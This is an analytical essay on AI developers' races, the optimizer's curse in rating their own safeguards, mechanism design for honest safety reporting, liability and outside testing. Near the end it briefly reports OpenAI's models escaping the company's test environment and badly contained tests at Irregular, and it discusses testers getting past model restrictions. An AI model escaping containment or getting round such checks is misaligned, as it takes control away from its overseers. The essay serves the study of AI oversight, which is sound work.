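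The argument from a careless rival is much weaker against a short delay than against a permanent stop, because the rival has less time to act. Suppose a rival has an even chance of taking a dangerous step within a year, and the risk is steady over that time. Its chance of doing so in any six weeks is about 8 percent. If six weeks of safety work would reduce the harm of the developer's own step from 2 to 1, waiting lowers that harm by 1. It raises the expected harm from the rival by at most 0.8, which is the figure if acting immediately would certainly have stopped the rival. Over four months the rival's chance is 21 percent, so waiting that long for the same improvement in safety is worthwhile only if acting immediately would have had less than about an even chance of stopping it.

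In the race model, a developer that is ahead can give up some of its lead to take more care. Anthropic has some experience of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei's claim that by holding back its Mythos model from February to June, the company probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

China is the rival Amodei worries about most. He wants any slowdown to preserve the lead of the United States and its allies, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists measures he supports to protect that lead, including limits on China's access to advanced chips and better protection against model theft. If these measures work, they lower r without any developer having to take a dangerous step. Anthropic says that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power. A large lead is a reason to think they could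 delay by some weeks or months and stay ahead, which weakens the case for hurrying.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, denies that Anthropic's strategy was ever to build safe AI before others could build unsafe AI. He calls its strategy the Race to the Top, which means showing that responsible practices are possible so that competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. He says that when people join Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. But he concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field.

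Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this concession is more damaging than Amodei acknowledges. By racing towards superintelligence to influence its competitors, Anthropic encourages them to race as well. If even the best safety practices are still badly inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, that influence does not justify racing, particularly since Amodei accepts that a company in second place can also set an example. In the model's terms, Amodei claims that Anthropic's presence makes rivals' releases less harmful, while Mowshowitz claims that it makes them happen sooner. Both claims are probably true, but neither writer offers a way to compare the sizes of the two effects.

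Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to who is making the judgement. He agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made his proposal. A company in that position can gain from an argument that it should stay ahead, even if it sincerely believes the argument. Karpf also asks whether the industry should police itself at all.

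OpenAI's answer is for developers to share safety standards. In an essay of 30 November, it complained that it often has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable rules. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that common thresholds would keep more cautious developers from being disadvantaged. OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control of the future, and that every leading laboratory should be willing to say the same. A developer that meant this would have to keep to it even if a rival were about to build such a system.

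One company's restraint can also do less good when companies don't know what their rivals are doing. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. If competitors don't believe in the delay, they have no reason to expect less from Anthropic in January, so the delay won't make them less likely to hurry.

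## Can an actor's claim to be the safer one be checked?

A developer relies on its opinion of its own safeguards when it releases an AI model because it thinks a rival would do worse, or when it discounts its peers' restraint because it thinks its security is better than theirs. In the model Vᵢ = C + Aᵢ so far, each developer knows its own Aᵢ exactly, but no real developer does. Safeguards are hard to judge even from inside a company, and some of the evidence appears only when someone gets past them.

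Suppose developer i has only an estimate, Zᵢ, equal to Aᵢ plus an error. The true values and errors are all independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Among five developers, the highest estimate averages 1.64, but that developer's true value averages only 0.82. If C is −1, the developer most confident in its safeguards thinks its release is worth +0.64 on average, but the release's true value averages −0.18.

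The actors in the example don't exaggerate their safety, but half of the variation in their estimates comes from real differences between safeguards and half from errors, so a high estimate reflects error as much as good safeguards.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) describe the general problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Anyone who chooses among several options by picking the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is right on average. The problem doesn't require an auction or a rival. For example, a manager choosing between factory sites will tend to pick one whose costs were underestimated.

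In their main example, a decision maker picks the option with the highest estimate from a set of three, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. If the options are equally good, the chosen one is worth 0.85 less than its estimate on average. If their true values are 1 apart, the average shortfall is 0.54, and the decision maker picks the best option 73 percent of the time. If they are 3 apart, the shortfall nearly vanishes, because true value, rather than error, usually determines which option has the highest estimate.

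The original article gave much lower figures for most of these cases, such as 0.22 where the correct figure was 0.54, so it understated the overoptimism it was analyzing. In a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) attributed the mistake to an error in their simulation and thanked an outside consultant, Tim Nieman, for pointing it out.

The curse can also occur inside a single company. Say a developer tries three equally good filters for dangerous requests and keeps the one that does best in testing. That filter's test score will be too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. The developer can easily correct for this by testing the chosen filter again on new material. The second test has its own error, but the developer didn't choose the filter based on that error, so the new score is as likely to be too low as too high. A company that keeps adjusting its safeguards until they pass the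 same test never gets this second score.

### Halving the estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to correct each estimate before comparing them, using what is known about how much the options are likely to differ. In the example with five developers, the correction is to halve:

E[Aᵢ | Z₁, ..., Zₙ] = Zᵢ/2.

The other developers' estimates appear on the left but not on the right. A developer that learns its estimate is the highest has no reason to lower it further, because it can't learn anything about its own safeguards from the others'. The bias in the raw estimates grows with the number of developers, but halving the estimates removes it however many developers there are.

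| Developers | Highest estimate | True value behind it | Overestimate if taken at face value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |

Errors about safeguards differ from errors about the common component in what a developer can learn from its peers' restraint. A developer that has halved its estimate of C still has to lower it further when peers hold back, because they were estimating the same thing. Their restraint gives it no reason to lower an already halved estimate of Aᵢ, unless they share a supplier or a test, as in the cases of correlated error.

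Halving their estimates would greatly reduce how many developers act. If everybody knows that C is −1, a developer should release only if it expects its Aᵢ to be above 1. If developers took their estimates at face value, 24 percent would release, and their releases would do slight harm, with an average value of −0.08. If they all halved their estimates first, only 8 percent would release, and the average value would be +0.32.

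Errors about safeguards also make restraint harder for others to interpret. In the earlier example, a developer lowered its estimate of C from 0.50 to 0.06 when a peer with ordinary safeguards held back. If only the peer knows how good its safeguards are, the developer's estimate falls to 0.18 instead. If the peer has to estimate their quality and treats that estimate as correct, the developer's estimate falls even less, to 0.24, because the peer may have held back over a weakness that its safeguards don't have.

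### What if nobody knows how much to subtract?

One half is the right fraction only because safeguards vary as much as the errors do. In general the fraction is

variance of Aᵢ / (variance of Aᵢ + variance of the error).

A developer should keep a fifth of its estimate if errors have twice the standard deviation of the real differences, and four fifths if they have half the standard deviation. A developer can easily get this fraction wrong, and the resulting error can be large. When the errors are twice as large, the highest of five estimates averages 2.60, but the true value behind it averages only 0.52. A developer that halves its estimate is still too optimistic by an average of 0.78.

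Statisticians face the same problem. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) proposes a correction for experiments that people select because the results look good, and warns that such corrections are sensitive to the assumptions made beforehand, arguably most of all when selection is involved. An analyst with thousands of past experiments can at least check those assumptions, but there are only a handful of leading AI developers and no long record of how their safeguards held up against the worst attacks. A developer could also claim to belong to a class of companies whose safeguards average 1 instead of 0, and so shrink its estimate towards the higher average.

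Compte and Postlewaite (2013), in *Simple Auctions*, think that economists assume far too much knowledge of this kind. A bidder at Sotheby's may decide that a painting is worth $1,100 to him without knowing whether that is high or low compared with the other bidders' values. He can't pull an unusually high estimate back towards the average, because he doesn't know the average. So in their model, each bidder subtracts the same amount from every estimate and chooses only the size of that amount.

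A winner's curse then appears even though each bidder's value is his own, because he is more likely to win when he has overestimated what the painting is worth to him. Olivier Compte studied this private-value curse in 2001, including how it changes with the number of bidders. With private values and errors distributed as in the example of the five developers, a bidder in a second-price auction should subtract nothing from his estimate when there are two bidders, 0.49 when there are five, and about 0.8 when there are ten. Vickrey's collector could ignore her rivals because she knew exactly what the painting was worth to her, but if she can be wrong about that and can't say how wrong, she has to take the number of rivals into account.

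This rule differs from the halving rule because it assumes less knowledge. Someone who knows how much safeguards vary can ignore the number of competitors, but someone who doesn't has to treat having the highest estimate as a warning, and a stronger one when there are more competitors. A fixed deduction is cruder than halving. With five developers, subtracting 0.82 from the highest estimate is right on average, but it is too much when that estimate is 1 and too little when it is 3. Still, a developer facing a new kind of release looks more like Compte and Postlewaite's bidder than Smith and Winkler's decision maker.

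They add that the warning applies whenever someone compares an option that is easy to evaluate, such as not buying, with one that is hard to evaluate. Releasing a model is much harder to evaluate than holding it back.

Another person's direct assessment is more informative than any rule of thumb. Suppose the developer with a raw estimate of 1.64 lets an outsider inspect its safeguards, and the outsider's estimate is equally accurate, with an independent error. The best estimate is now a third of the sum of the two. If the outsider puts the safeguards at 0, the developer should lower its best estimate from 0.82 to 0.55, and if the outsider puts them at −1, to 0.21. A peer supplies such evidence if it has tried to break into the developer's systems, but not if it has only declined to release its own model. A competitor may, however, have reasons to rate the safeguards too low.

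### Why a regulator can't simply ask

Actors who want only the common good can tell each other what they know about their safeguards, and none of them gains by misrepresenting it. Once profits are involved, a regulator that wants the safest developer to go first has to get honest answers from companies that all want to be chosen.

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism is economists' standard method for a simpler version of the problem. Participants report what each possible outcome is worth to them, the organiser picks the outcome with the highest total, and each participant pays for the loss that its presence causes the others. Suppose a company would gain 3 from a project that costs its neighbours 5. It could get the project approved by claiming a gain of 6, but it would then pay 5 and end up 2 worse off. Participants do best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report. The method works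 even if people care about who gets what, as the buyers of nuclear weapons did.

But it requires the neighbours to know their own losses. If those losses depend on the quality of the company's safeguards, the company has the best evidence of that quality. Its charge would then depend on its own description of its safeguards, and it would describe them favourably.

*Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2005) reviews ways to get participants to report their private information truthfully. If each participant's information can be reduced to one number, the organiser can often do this by setting payments so that a participant's report affects the outcome but not the price it pays for that outcome. This works as long as the number affects the participant's own payoff in roughly the way it affects everyone's.

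With two or more numbers, it generally doesn't. Suppose a regulator will license one of two developers. The licensed developer earns revenue that depends on demand for the product, plus a saving if its safeguards prevent accidents it would have to pay for. Each developer knows its own saving and has private evidence about demand, and true demand is the average of the two pieces of evidence. Consider two positions the first developer might be in.

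| | Evidence about demand | Saving from safeguards | Value of the licence to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better safeguards | 60 | 20 | 50 + half of the rival's evidence |
| Worse safeguards | 80 | 10 | 50 + half of the rival's evidence |

The licence is worth the same to the developer in both positions, so it would make the same choice from any menu of prices and chances of winning. But demand is the same whoever holds the licence, so the licence should go to the developer with the larger saving. If the rival's saving is 15, the first developer should win in the top row and lose in the bottom row. The regulator could try to make the developer indifferent between the two answers and hope it tells the truth, but this fails when the evidence can take a continuous range of values.

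Jehiel and Moldovanu proved a general version of this in 2001. If participants' evidence is independent, and even one participant has information with at least two dimensions that bears on others' payoffs, no system of questions and payments always produces the best outcome, except in special cases. Letting companies convey more information by bidding on several outcomes separately helps only if a company weighs its various pieces of evidence exactly as society would.

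The problem is harder because the regulator doesn't know what the companies believe about one another. A cautious regulator might want a procedure in which answering honestly is each company's best strategy whatever those beliefs are. Jehiel and Moldovanu report that when at least two participants have information with two or more dimensions, practically the only such procedures are those that ignore the answers.

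An ordinary auction avoids these difficulties by collecting little information from buyers. In *Multidimensional Mechanism Design for Auctions with Externalities* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1999), a buyer's private information is a list of what it would gain or lose under each possible winner, but its bid is a single number. In a second-price auction, a company that expects to gain 2 by winning and lose 3 by being outbid will bid 5, and so will one that expects to gain 5 and lose nothing. The paper's examples of decisions where it matters who wins include the siting of nuclear reactors and waste plants. A seller in such a case would learn little from the bids about what anyone was worried about.

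These results rule out a procedure that gets the best outcome every time, but one that gets it most of the time may still be good enough. In the example with five developers, picking the one with the highest honest estimate yields safeguards worth 0.82 on average, compared with 0 for a developer picked at random and 1.16 for the one that is truly best. The results do mean that a regulator shouldn't expect a questionnaire or an auction, however well designed, to replace an inspection.

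### Bets on each other's evidence

There is an exception when the participants' evidence is correlated, as it probably is among AI developers. The organiser can then ask each developer to predict what the others will report, and pay it according to how accurate its prediction is.

One suitable payment is the logarithm of the probability that the developer assigned to the actual outcome. Suppose a developer thinks there is an 80 percent chance that its rival's tests will show a danger. Its expected payment is −0.50 if it reports 80 percent and −0.69 if it reports 50 percent. It does best by reporting its true opinion, and when different private evidence leads to different predictions, the prediction reveals the evidence. If the payments are large enough, they outweigh whatever the developer could gain by misdescribing its safeguards.

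The stakes may have to be enormous, because the weaker the correlation, the less a developer's evidence changes its prediction, and the more money has to depend on small differences in that prediction. If a company can pay only so much, the impossibility returns whenever the evidence is close to independent. This is likely for safeguards, at least for the parts of a company's security that it built itself, because what a developer knows about a hole in its own network hardly changes what it should expect its rival's tests to show.

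### Paying after the results are in

In 2004, Claudio Mezzetti proposed a different solution, which delays payments until the results are known. In the first stage, participants report their evidence and the organiser picks the outcome that looks best. In the second, they report how the outcome affected them, and the organiser then settles the payments. Each participant receives an amount that rises and falls with the others' actual results. Its own result plus this payment therefore moves one for one with the total, which gives it an incentive to report its evidence honestly in the first stage so that the organiser can pick the outcome with the best total.

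Suppose a developer would earn 3 from a release that costs other people 2 if its safeguards are good and 10 if they are bad. If the developer never pays for those costs, it releases the model either way. If it has to cover them afterwards, it nets +1 or −7, and it should release only if it is more than 87.5 percent sure that its safeguards are good. Nobody has to ask how sure it is. The developer also doesn't have to separate C from Aᵢ, because the amount it pays reflects both.

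Legal liability is a rough version of the same idea. A company that pays for the harm it causes has a reason to find out how good its safeguards are before it acts, and to respond to what it finds. Oil leases use a milder form of the principle, since the government commonly takes a royalty on the oil extracted as well as an upfront payment.

Jehiel and Moldovanu call Mezzetti's insight valuable but doubt the mechanism. A participant's second-stage report affects only what others receive, so the participant does equally well whether it lies or tells the truth. It may also take years before anybody knows the results. They compare the mechanism to a buyer and seller of a used car agreeing on the price after the buyer has driven it for a year. The buyer's opinion of the car would be subjective and hard to verify, and his driving would have affected its condition.

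Courts solve some of these problems but create others. A victim who will receive the damages cares about the outcome but has a reason to exaggerate the harm, so a judge has to assess the claim. For AI, it may also be hard to establish whose release did the harm. If criminals used a stolen copy of a model, or a second company imitated the first, the original developer may never have to pay.

The worst difficulty is that a disaster could cost far more than the company responsible could pay. Suppose a company's total assets are worth 100, a release would earn it 8, and a disaster would cost the public 1,000.

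| | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Result for the company if it pays in full | Result if it can pay at most 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful developer | 0.5% | 5 | +3 | +7.5 |
| Careless developer | 5% | 50 | −42 | +3 |

If developers must pay for all the harm they cause, only the careful one goes ahead, but if payment is capped at what the company owns, both do. Telling them apart is worth 45 to the public, but the difference between them costs the careless company only 4.5. Once the damage exceeds what the company owns, a worse disaster costs it nothing more, so liability is weakest for the harms that people worry about most. After a large enough catastrophe, there may also be no court to hear a claim.

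Compulsory insurance can raise the ceiling. In this example, cover of a little more than 160 would be enough to stop the careless developer, provided that the insurer charged that developer for its actual risk. The insurer would have to inspect the safeguards before the release to learn which kind of developer it was dealing with. Anyone who wanted to demand a deposit or a tax in advance would have to do the same, because any payment due before the results are known has to be based on an estimate of Aᵢ.

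### Who looks at the safeguards now

Most of what outsiders know about a developer's safeguards comes from the developer. When a leading company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the tests it ran and the level of risk it assigned to the model. No outsider has better access, but the people who rate the safeguards work for the company that built them, and the rating may determine whether a product can go on sale. As with the thresholds in Anthropic's old policy, the company may have a reason not to find the risks it is testing for.

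System cards are also likely to suffer from the optimizer's curse. A company that chooses the safeguards with the best test scores, and then reports those same scores, will overstate how well the safeguards work even if it is honest.

The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body, so the developer doesn't choose or pay its staff. But the institute needs the developer's cooperation, because it tests models before release by agreement. Some of its tests try to get past a model's restrictions, and the results are direct evidence about one part of Aᵢ. They are much weaker evidence about whether a thief could steal the weights, or whether the developer would notice customers misusing the model and act on it.

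METR, a non-profit research organisation, is best known for measuring how long a task an AI model can complete without help. These measurements bear mainly on C, because a model that can work alone for a day is more dangerous whoever controls it. They don't show which developer is safest, so a developer can't support a claim to be the safer one with tests of what its model can do.

The parts of Aᵢ that matter most may be visible only from inside, including who can copy the weights, whether anybody reads the alarms, and what managers do when a safety test fails a week before a launch. Embedded evaluators are outsiders with employee-like access, so they might see these things. Anthropic promised such evaluators in September 2026, and OpenAI had reached an agreement with four organisations by November. An agreement on access is not itself a finding, and its value as evidence will depend on whether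 the evaluators are allowed to publish bad news without the company's approval and to stay on afterwards.

Illinois SB 315 contains audit requirements, which would make checking less reliant on a company's goodwill. How much an audit reveals about Aᵢ depends on what the auditor does. Comparing a company's records with its written policy can show whether it keeps its word, but a company can follow a weak policy perfectly, so an auditor who tries to break in learns more about Aᵢ.

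### Choosing one's own examiner

Who picks the tester matters a good deal. Suppose 30 percent of developers have a serious weakness, and a competent outside test finds such a weakness 70 percent of the time. A developer that passes one test still has an 11 percent chance of being weak. If it can quietly hire three testers and publish only the reports that clear it, a weak developer will get at least one clean report about two times in three. The chance that a developer with a clean report is weak then rises to 22 percent, even if all three testers are honest. Requiring developers to announce every test before it starts would prevent this and add almost no burden.

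Using the same tester for every developer makes their results easier to compare. An error that affects two developers equally cancels out when judging which is safer, even if it badly distorts a judgement of whether either is safe enough. If the error in each developer's result has a standard deviation of 1 and the two errors have a correlation of 0.9, the error in the difference between the results has a standard deviation of 0.45. With two unrelated testers it is 1.41. At present each developer reports its own tests in its own format, which is a poor basis for comparing them.

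One good outside test of each developer would help somewhat. In the example of five developers, combining each company's own estimate with an equally accurate independent one raises the top-rated company's true safeguards from an average of 0.82 to 0.95. The best possible average is 1.16.

Several events in 2026 gave developers reason to distrust their own estimates, including the badly contained tests at Irregular and the escape of OpenAI's models from the company's own test environment. Irregular was itself an outside tester, so involving an outsider does not guarantee safety.

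In all these cases, the safeguards turned out to be worse than the developers had thought. The optimizer's curse predicts this, but the pattern isn't strong evidence for it, because a company that finds its safeguards are better than it thought has no incident to disclose. The incidents show that developers make real errors, but not how large those errors are compared with the true differences between companies. A developer needs to know that to decide how much weight to give its own estimate.

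Developers could start to measure that number. Before each outside test, a company could publish a prediction, such as how many hours the testers will need to get past its filters. After a dozen tests, anyone could see whether its predictions ran too high and by how much, and correct its next claim. A company that predicted well would have better evidence than its own opinion of its safeguards.
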